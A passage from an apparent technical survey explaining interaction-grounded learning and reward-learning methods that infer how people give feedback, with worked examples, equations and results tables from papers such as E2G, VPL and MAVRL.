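The second factor, $\Delta\psi = \psi_1 - \psi_0$, measures how well the decoder separates good outcomes from bad ones. Since it doesn't depend on the policy, any decoder with a positive $\Delta\psi$ ranks all policies correctly.

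The product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens when a reversed decoder is paired with a policy worse than the bad one. Suppose exactly one of the $K$ actions is correct and the bad policy chooses uniformly at random, so its value is $1/K$. With ten actions, the correct decoder and policy score $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.9$. A reversed decoder with a policy that always picks a wrong action scores $(0 - 0.1) \times (-1) = 0.1$.

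| Actions $K$ | Value of random policy | Right pair | Reversed pair | Constant decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two-button device is a noisy version of the first row, which is why its two readings still tied after the subtraction.

Having many actions helps only because it makes a random choice likely to be unacceptable. If six of ten actions were acceptable in every context, the random policy would have a value of 0.6. The right decoder and policy would score 0.4 and the reversed pair 0.6, so the learner would choose an unacceptable action every time. An assistant whose random answers usually satisfy people would have this problem.

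Xie and colleagues rule it out with a second assumption, *identifiability*. If $\pi^*$ and $\psi^*$ are the best policy and decoder, it requires

$$\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi^* \;\geq\; V(\pi_{\text{bad}}) + \eta$$

for some $\eta > 0$. No reversed pair can score more than $V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$, so the right pair wins by at least $\eta$. The condition is stricter than it needs to be. With three actions and noisy feedback for which $\Delta\psi^* = 0.5$, the right pair scores only 0.33, which fails the condition. But the same noise limits a reversed decoder to $\Delta\psi = -0.5$, so the reversed pair scores 0.17 and still loses.

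### The E2G algorithm and its guarantee

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Exploit Ground learning (E2G), alternates between gathering data and using it:

1. Take one action at random and add the context, action and feedback to the exploration data.
2. Find the policy and decoder that maximise the average of $K\,\psi(y)\,\pi(a \mid x) - \psi(y)$ over these data. The factor $K$ corrects for the data having come from random actions, each with probability $1/K$.
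3. Follow the resulting policy for a number of steps, then return to step 1. This number is zero during a warm-up period and grows slowly afterwards.

The warm-up is necessary because, with little data, chance can make the reversed pair look better. It lasts about $2K^2/\eta^2$ steps, multiplied by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of policies and decoders under consideration. With ten actions and perfect feedback, $\eta$ is 0.8, so $2K^2/\eta^2$ is about 310. With two actions, $\eta$ is zero, so the warm-up never ends.

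For a fixed set of data, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated score of any pair. $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. Once $\varepsilon$ is at most $\eta/2$, the learned policy's value is, with high probability, within $2\varepsilon/\Delta\psi^*$ of the best. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the best decoder has $\Delta\psi^* = 0.5$, the loss is at most 0.2. Over $T$ steps of E2G, the total reward lost grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per step falls tenfold when the learner runs a thousand times as long.

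The score also provides a check on the decoder's sign. If the score exceeds $V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$ by more than the statistical error, the sign can't be reversed. This check needs no labels, but it depends on conditional independence and on an upper bound on the bad policy's value.

### Learning from images of ones and zeros

In the main experiment, the context was a handwritten digit and the action was a guess at the digit. The feedback was an image of a handwritten 1 after a correct guess and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one. With linear models, 60,000 examples and 16 runs, a learner trained with E2G's objective reached 82.2% accuracy. A learner given the true reward for each of its guesses reached 85.6%, and one given the correct digit reached 90.6%.

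Training often found the reversed solution, even though the right one scores nine times as high here. This is probably because the objective is a product, so the gradient with respect to one factor is the other factor. If both factors start slightly below zero, training pushes both further down. The sign depends mostly on the initial weights, much as the starting point determines which of the two readings mean-field inference reaches.

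Xie and colleagues added two fixes. They restarted training until the score passed a threshold near 0.1, the highest score a reversed pair can reach. They also measured the share of feedback from random guesses that the decoder classified as good, and replaced $\psi$ with $1 - \psi$ if that share was above half. The right decoder would classify about 10% of that feedback as good, and the reversed one about 90%. So in practice they relied twice on the knowledge that random guesses usually fail, once in the objective and once in this correction.

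### Why clustering the feedback isn't enough

A simpler approach would sort the feedback into groups, decide which group means success, and then train a policy in the usual way. Xie and colleagues note that this would work on the task above, but they construct ten tasks that no such method can solve.

The guessing game stays the same, but in task $i$ a correct guess shows an image of the digit $i$, and a wrong guess shows a random image of one of the other nine digits. Random guesses are right one time in ten, so each digit makes up 10% of the feedback in every task. A method that uses only the feedback therefore gets identical data from all ten tasks and must decode the digits the same way in each. In the task where the digit with the lowest decoded reward means "correct", the policy that maximises decoded reward is always wrong.

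Interaction-grounded learning succeeds because it also uses information about which actions led to which feedback. In task 3, the decoder that treats a 3 as good can reach a score of 0.9, while the one that treats a 5 as good can reach only 0.011. The second score is so low because even the best policy for that decoder, which guesses wrong every time, gets a 5 only one ninth of the time.

### When the feedback contains the action

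Conditional independence prevents the learner from settling on the wrong concept. Without it, the objective rewards the decoder for detecting anything in the feedback that the policy can control. Suppose a device has ten buttons, and its light is bright only after the one button that saves battery power is pressed. A decoder that treats bright as good, paired with a policy that always presses that button, scores $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, the same as the intended solution.

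Brain signals often break the assumption in this way. If a machine shows a person a number and records their brain's response, the recording reflects both the number and whether it was the right one. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) begin *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* by showing that some assumption is unavoidable. If the feedback merely repeats the context and the action, and these determine the reward, a correct decoder exists. But the learner can't find that decoder, because every possible reward function would produce the same data.

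They then give an example in which the original objective fails. There are ten contexts and ten actions, and the correct action is the one that matches the context. The feedback is the action's number, plus one if the action was correct, wrapping around at ten. The correct policy produces all ten feedback values equally often, and so does the random policy, so the correct policy scores zero with every decoder. A policy that always chooses action 1 gets the feedback "1" in nine contexts out of ten. With a decoder that treats "1" as good, it scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. (The paper reports 0.9 for a decoder that treats "2" as good, but under the stated rule that pair scores zero. The argument holds anyway.)

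Their remedy assumes that the feedback is independent of the context once the action and the reward are given, and it treats each action separately. For one action, it trains a decoder $\psi$ on the feedback and a predictor $f$ that estimates the reward from the context. Making the two agree isn't enough, since both could output 0 all the time. The loss therefore subtracts their disagreement on shuffled pairs, where the context comes from one round and the feedback from another:

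$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \psi(y))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[(f(x) - \psi(y))^2\big] = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \psi).$$

Shuffling doesn't change the average of $f^2$ or $\psi^2$, so only the covariance remains. If the action succeeds with probability $\rho$ in the data, the covariance equals $\rho(1-\rho)(f_1 - f_0)(\psi_1 - \psi_0)$. The subscripts again denote averages over good and bad outcomes, so the covariance is zero if either $f$ or $\psi$ is constant.

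Reversing both $f$ and $\psi$ leaves this loss unchanged, so the correct and reversed solutions have equal loss however many actions there are. The method chooses between them afterwards, separately for each action. The designer supplies a policy under which the action is known to succeed less than half the time, and the learner flips the decoder for that action if it implies otherwise. A policy under which the action succeeds more than half the time also works, as long as the designer knows which kind it is.

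Xie and colleagues tested this on 271 classification datasets, with feedback consisting of two numbers, the action and the reward. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method averaged 50.1% accuracy, against 58.4% for a learner given the reward. The original method averaged 11.9%, well below the 22.6% from always giving the same answer. Across all 271 datasets, the new method averaged only 35.7%, about ten points better than a constant answer, so it seems to need a lot of data.

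They also simulated a brain-computer interface with software based on real human scans. The simulated person imagined a 7, an 8 or a 9, and the feedback mixed their perception of the machine's guess with their judgement of it. The original method stayed at chance, while the new one reached 89.1% accuracy with 1% noise and 64.3% with 10% noise.

### Enforcing independence with mutual information

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, kept the original assumption and built it into the loss. If $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward, they minimise

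$$I(Y; X, A \mid R_\psi) - \beta\, I(X, A; R_\psi).$$

The first term is zero when the feedback adds no information about the context and action beyond the decoded reward. The second lowers the score, which is better, when the decoded reward depends on what the learner did. In the digit task with clean feedback, the right decoder scores $-0.325\beta$ nats, where 0.325 is the entropy of a reward that comes one time in ten. A constant decoder scores $+0.325$. The reversed decoder ties exactly with the right one, as it does under any score based only on information. Hu and colleagues again choose between them by assuming that the policy that gathered the data usually fails.

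This loss is safe only if the decoder takes nothing but the feedback as input. Suppose it also takes the action and outputs 1 whenever the guess is below five. The decoded reward is then unrelated to correctness, but it is 1 half the time and completely determined by the action, so the second term is $0.693\beta$. The total is $0.325 - 0.693\beta$, which is lower than the right decoder's loss for any $\beta$ above about 0.9. Hu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 10. They prove a bound on how far such a decoder can violate the independence assumption, but here the bound is 3.7 nats, far above the largest possible violation of 0.325 nats.

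Hu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With clean feedback, accuracy was 81.6% when the decoder saw only the feedback and 62.5% when it also saw the context and action. Removing the second term lowered the feedback-only decoder's accuracy to 55.7%. The method matched E2G on clean feedback and did better under all four kinds of noise tested. But results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 10 points.

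### When users have different conventions

The methods so far assume that everyone gives feedback in the same way, which isn't true in online recommendation. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that older users click more than three times as often as younger ones, and that readers clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. The paper therefore lets feedback depend on the context, which includes the user, as well as on the reward. It assumes only that a given user reacts to all successes alike and to all failures alike.

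The learner can no longer compare feedback between users, so it predicts *its own action* from the context and the feedback. The feedback depends on the action only through the reward, so it can improve this prediction only by revealing the reward. Suppose the learner chose at random among ten items and the user likes exactly one of them. After a good reaction, the liked item has probability 1, and after a bad reaction, each of the other nine has probability $1/9$. Maghakian and colleagues infer a reward whenever the feedback more than doubles the probability of the action taken, which here means raising it above 0.2. With only two items, the probability is 1 after either reaction, so the rule can't distinguish good reactions from bad ones.

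In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users applied good words to bad outcomes and bad words to good ones. The method separated both the users and the words into the correct groups.

On data from a real recommendation system, however, the learner sometimes maximised feedback that was obviously negative. It treated rare reactions as good, but people ignore most of what a website shows them, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval. Maghakian and colleagues added a third state, so a user can be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. They also had the designer supply a rule that flags some feedback as definitely negative. This rule may miss cases of dissatisfaction, but it must never flag a satisfied user. The few partial labels from this rule replaced the rarity of success as the anchor.

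### An estimate that is never too high

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first performance guarantee for this setting. They return to two states and make two assumptions about every context. The expected rewards of the $K$ actions sum to at most $\alpha < K/2$, and the best action's expected reward is at least $\theta > \alpha/(K-\alpha)$. The learner infers a reward only if the probability of its own action, given the context and feedback, is at least $\theta/\alpha$.

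For example, suppose the best of five actions succeeds 90% of the time and each of the others succeeds 10% of the time. The expected rewards add up to 1.3, so the threshold is $0.9/1.3 = 0.69$. After good feedback, the best action has a probability of 0.69 and each of the others 0.08. After bad feedback, these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.24. The estimate is therefore 1 only when the best action succeeds, and a success by another action counts as 0.

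This estimate can be too low but never too high, and it is exact for the best action. The learner can't raise its score by decoding failures as successes, which is how the all-ones decoder would otherwise score highest. A policy that maximises the estimate also maximises the true reward.

These properties hold only if the probabilities are exact. A small error near the threshold could change the estimate from 0 to 1, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the sharp step with a ramp. They tested the ramp on a version of the digit task in which a correct guess brings up the next digit and a wrong guess brings up the previous one. A 4 therefore means "correct" if the true digit was 3 and "wrong" if it was 5. Accuracy was 90.3% with the ramp and 89.4% with the step. Zhang and colleagues call the ramp's advantage clear, but the 0.9-point difference is small compared with the standard deviations, which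 were about 4 points over four runs.

They also trained a language model to choose among five answers to each of 20,000 questions, using only simulated users' written replies as feedback. The average reward rose during training. But the decoder was a pretrained Llama model, so it may have been able to recognise satisfied replies from its pretraining, which makes the experiment a weaker test of learning from unexplained feedback.

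### Feedback that comes at the end

In many uses, the learner takes several steps before anyone reacts. A booking assistant, for example, might ask a question and then make a reservation. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case, assuming that the reward depends only on the final situation and the last action.

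The new difficulty is that in some final states, the reward is the same whatever the learner does next. For example, a chatbot that has lost track of the conversation may give poor answers from then on. The learner can recognise such a state because the feedback there doesn't help to predict the last action. But it can't tell whether the constant reward is high or low, so it can't decide whether to steer towards the state or away from it. Zhang and colleagues require the designer to supply this reward, such as 0 for a generic "I don't know".

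The extension also slows learning, because the learner must learn how to reach each final state before it can interpret the feedback there. The total loss grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. In a three-step simulation where the feedback was reversed in 30% of episodes, depending on the context, the average reward approached 0.7, where the best possible was 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and film booking dialogues, with wrong options written by a language model, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

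### Inferring the task from unlabelled instructions

Roboticists worked on a similar problem about ten years before interaction-grounded learning had a name. They wanted to let people teach a machine from scratch with whatever signals they preferred, as Grizou puts it in his thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*. An early system by Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer needed some known signals to get started. In 2014, *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, by Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, described a method that needs no known signals.

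It assumes that the user has one of a limited number of tasks in mind, such as sending an agent to one of the 25 cells of a grid. After each move, the user produces a signal that means "correct" or "incorrect". The machine doesn't know the task or which signals mean what, but each candidate task implies a label for every signal. If the goal is the top left cell, the signal after a move to the left should mean "correct". The method uses this as follows:

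1. For each candidate task, label all the past signals as that task implies.
2. Leave out one signal at a time, fit a model of "correct" and "incorrect" signals to the rest, and calculate how probable the omitted signal is under its label. Allow for the model's own error rate.
3. Multiply these probabilities to get the task's score.
4. Accept a task when its score is sufficiently far above that of every other task. Until then, prefer moves for which the candidate tasks make different predictions about the signal.

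Similar signals get the same label under the true task, but under a wrong task the two groups of labeled signals overlap, and the signals become harder to predict.

The score is a pseudo-likelihood, like the one in Internal Coherence Maximization, but it doesn't favour constant labels in the same way. It scores signals the user has already produced instead of labels the learner chooses. Suppose the two kinds of signal form equally large groups four standard deviations apart on a single scale. If every move is correct under a task, all the signals have to be modelled as one broad group, which lowers the score by about 0.8 nats per signal compared with the correct labels.

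Grizou and colleagues mainly applied their method to brain responses to an agent's mistakes. Earlier systems could classify these responses with about 80% accuracy, but only after 30 to 40 minutes of calibration for each user. Related work on brain-controlled spelling had avoided calibration by using the fact that only one event in six evokes the relevant response. Grizou and colleagues wanted to avoid this rarity assumption, which is similar to the one in interaction-grounded learning. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025), which is about recovering what a person has in mind from unlabelled brain signals, cites both lines of research.

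The method relies on the list of tasks instead of the rarity assumption. If the true task isn't on the list, the machine may accept whichever wrong task makes the signals look most orderly. An early mistake can also persist, because once the machine accepts a task, it uses that task's labels to interpret the signals for the next one.

Even a complete list can leave the sign undetermined. Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped world, where the goal is at either the left or the right end of the top bar. If the agent moves only left and right along the bar, every move that is correct for one goal is incorrect for the other, so the two tasks give opposite but equally orderly labels to the signals. If the agent moves only up and down the stem, the two tasks give the same labels, so the agent learns what the signals mean but not where the goal is. It needs both kinds of move, because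 those on the stem establish what the signals mean and those on the bar then reveal the goal.

The method therefore fails on any pair of tasks if no move the agent can make has the same label under both. For example, it fails in a corridor with a possible goal at each end if the agent can only move left or right. Letting the agent stand still would solve the problem, since stopping halfway is wrong for both goals. On the grid, no single move has the same label under all 25 tasks, but for any two goals, standing still in a third cell is wrong under both.

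The method also fails on the two-button device. If exactly one button is good, "A is good" and "B is good" give opposite labels to every press. A third button, C, would break the tie. If A brings up green and the other two bring up red, "A is good" gives each colour a single meaning, but "B is good" requires red to mean "correct" after B and "incorrect" after C. Interaction-grounded learning also needs at least three actions for the right pair to outscore the reversed one, because in both cases the learner needs to know that most actions are wrong.

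## Reward models that also infer how people give feedback

Unlike interaction-grounded learning, which starts from signals whose meaning is unknown, most reward models for language assistants learn from feedback with an agreed meaning, in which a person picks the better of two responses. These models still need an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices, because people make mistakes, have biases and misunderstand what they are judging. If a model learns these habits along with the reward, either one can explain a choice, so the model can fit the choices well without learning what people want.

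### What comparisons leave open

The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It is the Boltzmann model from the first section applied to two options. If A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, a person picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}} = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

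The *rationality* $\beta$ sets how closely a person's choices follow rewards. At 0 the person picks at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the better option.

Suppose someone picks A over B 88% of the time. A reward gap of 2 with a rationality $\beta$ of 1 would produce this rate, since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. So would a gap of 1 with a $\beta$ of 2, or a gap of −2 with a $\beta$ of −1. The person might care a lot and choose carelessly, care less and choose carefully, or prefer B and usually pick A anyway. Comparing more options doesn't show which is true, because multiplying every reward by a nonzero number and dividing $\beta$ by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged.

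Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice just as well as rewards of 50 and 0. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own zero point, so the rewards don't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

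A wrong scale or zero point doesn't change which option is best for one person, but a wrong scale can change which option a system chooses when it adds up several people's rewards. Say Alice prefers A by 1 and has a rationality of 2, while Bob prefers B by 1.5 and has a rationality of 1. A model that assumes a rationality of 1 for everyone infers that Alice prefers A by 2 and Bob prefers B by 1.5. It chooses A, although B has the higher true total, because it treats Alice's more consistent choices as a stronger preference.

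The sign of $\beta$ matters even for one person. Designers settle it by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they like. This is a mild assumption, but designers can't confirm it from the comparisons alone.

Constant collapse is less of a danger here because people supply the labels. A reward model that gives A and B the same reward predicts 50% and has an average loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.37 for one that predicts the correct 88%. But if the model of the person is flexible enough to predict the choices by itself, the reward can still collapse to a constant.

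### Separating values from biases

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from what someone does. Its original form assumes that the person acts optimally. A reward of zero everywhere is then consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 2000. Assuming Boltzmann choices with a fixed, positive $\beta$ rules out the zero reward for anyone who behaves consistently, because a zero reward would predict random behaviour. But, as Demski objected, using a Boltzmann model means mistaking people's systematic errors for preferences.

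*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies what happens when a learner tries to infer a person's mistakes as well as their reward, without assuming anything about the mistakes. It describes the person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The learner knows the behaviour perfectly and has to find a pair for which $p(R)$ equals it. Every reward fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. Whatever the learner then does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

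Watching the person in more situations can resolve some other ambiguities about rewards, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a preference for simple explanations would, and found three degenerate pairs that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward | Implied view of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
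| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Always does the worst thing |

They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program can run the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, then use the resulting behaviour to build any of the three pairs with a few more instructions, so each of the three needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The same reasoning applies to the sign of the reward, since replacing a sensible pair $(p, R)$ with $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ does for each reward what $p$ does for its negative, takes only two negations.

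Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs, but the proof doesn't establish this and their support for it is informal. For example, thinking about the digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and a correct planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. But this complexity also appears in the behaviour, so any explanation has to account for it. The correct pair might even be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate pairs, which are built from it, would be slightly longer. The argument also seems to undermine physics, where starting with nothing and making the law a list of everything that happens would be nearly as short as the shortest combination of laws and initial conditions.

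These replies weaken the conjecture more than they weaken the result about signs. If the negated pair takes three extra bits, a learner that favours short programs gives the correct pair odds of 8 to 1, and no further observation can improve those odds because both pairs predict the same behaviour. This matters little to a physicist who only wants to predict events, but it matters to a learner that will maximise $R$, because the two rewards recommend opposite things. Excluding the three pairs in the table by name would still leave slight variations on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people must already share some of these because they often agree about one another's mistakes.

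In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) replaced the assumed planner with a trainable one and fitted it to demonstrations. This could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a trainable planner only approximates an exact one, and they lost much more accuracy through the approximation than they gained by learning the bias. They recommended a middle ground between relying on data and relying on known human biases, which may help explain why Shah later defended simple fixed models against Demski.

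Modelling people's biases correctly helps avoid errors, and it can also let a learner infer more from a biased person's choices than from a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person starts near a hole, with rewards in two directions beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. If each reward is equally likely to be larger, this choice gives one bit of information to a learner that accounts for the optimism.

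### How far ahead a speaker is planning

A learner can sometimes infer a habit and a reward together if the habit has its own distinguishable effect on the feedback. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a game about picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted. A guide who knows these values sends a tourist one message, either an *instruction* to take a particular mushroom or a *description* such as "blue is worth −2".

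The guide's *horizon* $H$ is the number of patches the tourist will visit, of which the guide can see only the first. The model assumes that the guide weighs that patch against the unseen ones,

$$U = \tfrac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{H}\big)\,U_{\text{future}},$$

and picks messages with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. If $H = 1$, "take the spotted red one" means only that it beats the other two mushrooms in this patch. If $H$ is large, the same words suggest that red or spotted mushrooms are good in general. Guides with short horizons tend to give instructions and those with long horizons descriptions, so the type of message is evidence about the horizon. The listener works out the probability of every combination of horizon and feature values, then sums over the horizons.

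Sumers and colleagues collected 2,772 messages from 99 people and gave them to listeners with different assumptions. Each listener then chose mushrooms in new patches, and in a further test went on learning from the results of its own choices:

| Listener | Reward in new patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes $H = 1$ | 0.83 | 9.76 |
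| Assumes $H = 4$ | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best choices. On the first measure, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly and some with a long horizon spoke as if they had a short one. Sumers and colleagues set $\beta$ to the value that worked best for the last two listeners in the table, which may slightly favour those two.

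Most of the model stayed fixed. The listener was given the meaning of each message and the assumption that guides wanted to help, and it had to infer only one of the guides' habits. The model also had a second rationality parameter, for how the guide expects a literal listener to behave. Sumers and colleagues fixed it at 3 because the data could not identify both parameters at once. The Bradley–Terry model has the same trade-off.

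### What an evaluator believes happened

People also give misleading feedback when they misperceive what they are judging. In an early experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as feedback on what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval should teach the learner that grasping is good.

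They describe each behaviour by the strengths of a set of features. A reward vector $R$ gives each feature a value. The linear map $\Lambda$ combines $R$ with the features that are really present, which gives the true value of each behaviour. A second linear map $\mathcal{E}$ combines $R$ with the features the evaluator believes are present, which gives the evaluator's score. If the learner knows both maps and all the scores, the uncertainty left in the true values is exactly

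$$\Lambda\big(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the rewards that the learner considers possible. The kernel, $\ker \mathcal{E}$, contains every change to the reward that would leave all the scores the same. Such a change is harmless if it also leaves the true values the same, and otherwise the learner can't tell which values are right.

Suppose there are two features, "grasped" and "only in front". The camera angle is so poor that the evaluator thinks every hand in front of the ball is grasping it, and scores it 1. The learner can infer that grasping is worth 1. But the evaluator never believes that a hand is only in front, so no score depends on that feature and the learner can't infer its value. One video from the side, in which the evaluator recognises a hand that is only in front and scores it 0, removes the ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that the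 ambiguity always disappears if the true features of every behaviour can be reproduced by adding and subtracting the evaluator's beliefs. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many individual videos as long as the beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

The result assumes that the learner already knows what the evaluator believes, but a model of those beliefs can also be uninformative. Lang and Forré give the example of a model with a single feature, "goodness". It fits any true values and any scores, but specifying it requires knowing how good each behaviour is, which is what the learner is trying to find out. For practical use, they suggest building a belief model from the internal features of a large pretrained model. This belief model doesn't have to match the evaluator's, as long as it can represent every combination of values and scores that the evaluator's model allows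 and leaves no ambiguity of its own. These two requirements probably conflict, because a richer set of features covers more possible evaluators but also needs more varied feedback to remove the ambiguity. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

### One reward behind several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback leave different things about the reward uncertain, so a learner can combine them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from four kinds of feedback, each with its own probability model. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and demonstrations follow the Boltzmann model, applied to the long-run value of each action. For ratings, the model adds random noise to a behaviour's total reward, and the rating is whichever of several ordered intervals the result falls into. For stops, the chance that a supervisor intervenes rises as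 the behaviour falls further short of the best available. A network maps each situation and action to a distribution over rewards, and training raises a variational bound that adds up the log-likelihoods of all four kinds of feedback.

Combining several kinds of feedback doesn't automatically separate the reward from the person's habits. Doubling every reward and halving the sensitivity settings for comparisons, demonstrations and stops leaves all three likelihoods unchanged. Ratings fix the scale only because the model assumes a standard amount of noise in them. Combining feedback is more useful for finding the reward's sign, because one kind with a trusted meaning can show how to interpret another. For example, if nobody knew whether a labeller's "A" meant "A is better" or "A is worse", a few stops could settle it, because the reversed reward would predict stops after good actions.

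Baur and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds and three control tasks. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
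| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combined learner received all the feedback that the other four received separately, so part of its advantage comes from having more data. When the total amount of feedback was equal, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on the control tasks, but on the grids one informative kind often did better than a mixture.

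In the more relevant test, Baur and colleagues gave the learner a wrong model of the person, either by making one kind of simulated feedback noisier than the model assumed or by changing how readily the supervisor stopped the agent. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its score when comparisons, ratings or stops were misspecified, while learners that relied on the affected kind alone kept between 22% and 79%. When demonstrations were misspecified, the combined learner kept only 38% of its score on one grid and 50% on the other, about the same as when all four kinds were misspecified. So a confident but wrong model of one kind of feedback can outweigh correct models of the other three. Inferring the noise settings along with the reward is possible in principle and might help. But all the feedback was simulated with the same four formulas, so real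 human biases would be a harder test.

### One variable for each user

All these methods assume a single reward. If users want different things, it averages their preferences or matches the majority's. Poddar and colleagues' *variational preference learning* (VPL) gives each user a latent variable $z$. An encoder takes several of the user's comparisons and outputs a distribution over $z$, and the reward model computes $r(x, z)$ for a response $x$. Training maximises a variational bound, as in a variational autoencoder.

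The case of two equally large groups with opposite tastes shows when $z$ is worth using. In every comparison, one group always picks A and the other always picks B. A model that ignores $z$ can only predict 50%, at a cost of $\ln 2$ per comparison. A model that uses $z$ to record the user's group predicts every choice perfectly but pays $\ln 2$ in the KL term, once per user. With $n$ comparisons per user, it gains

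$$n \ln 2 - \ln 2 = (n-1)\ln 2.$$

One comparison gives no gain, because recording the answer takes exactly as many nats as it saves. Four comparisons give a gain of 2.08 nats. If users instead pick their group's favourite only 88% of the time, a model can gain at most 0.70 nats from four comparisons. The gain also shrinks when users mostly agree, and it is zero if only one of the four comparisons divides the groups.

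Poddar and colleagues therefore require several comparisons from each person. Their main language test used UltraFeedback-P, in which simulated users choose by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, according to scores from GPT-4. They removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. With two types of user and a small GPT-2 model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached 49.8% accuracy, as expected from the two-group case, and VPL reached 74.8%. With four types, they reached 53.5% and 61.5% respectively.

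Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards had very different sizes for different users, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. If a user always picks A over B, the likelihood of that choice keeps rising as the reward gap grows, from 99.3% at a gap of 5 to 99.995% at a gap of 10, so the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and improved the policies in their simulated robot tasks, but it doesn't recover how much each person cares.

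The user variable can also capture habits unrelated to taste. Someone who misunderstood the instructions and always clicked the *worse* response produces the same data as someone with the opposite preferences. VPL would group them together, and a personalised assistant would then reliably give the confused user responses they dislike. A single reward for everyone would at least have treated those clicks as noise.

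### When the user variable collapses

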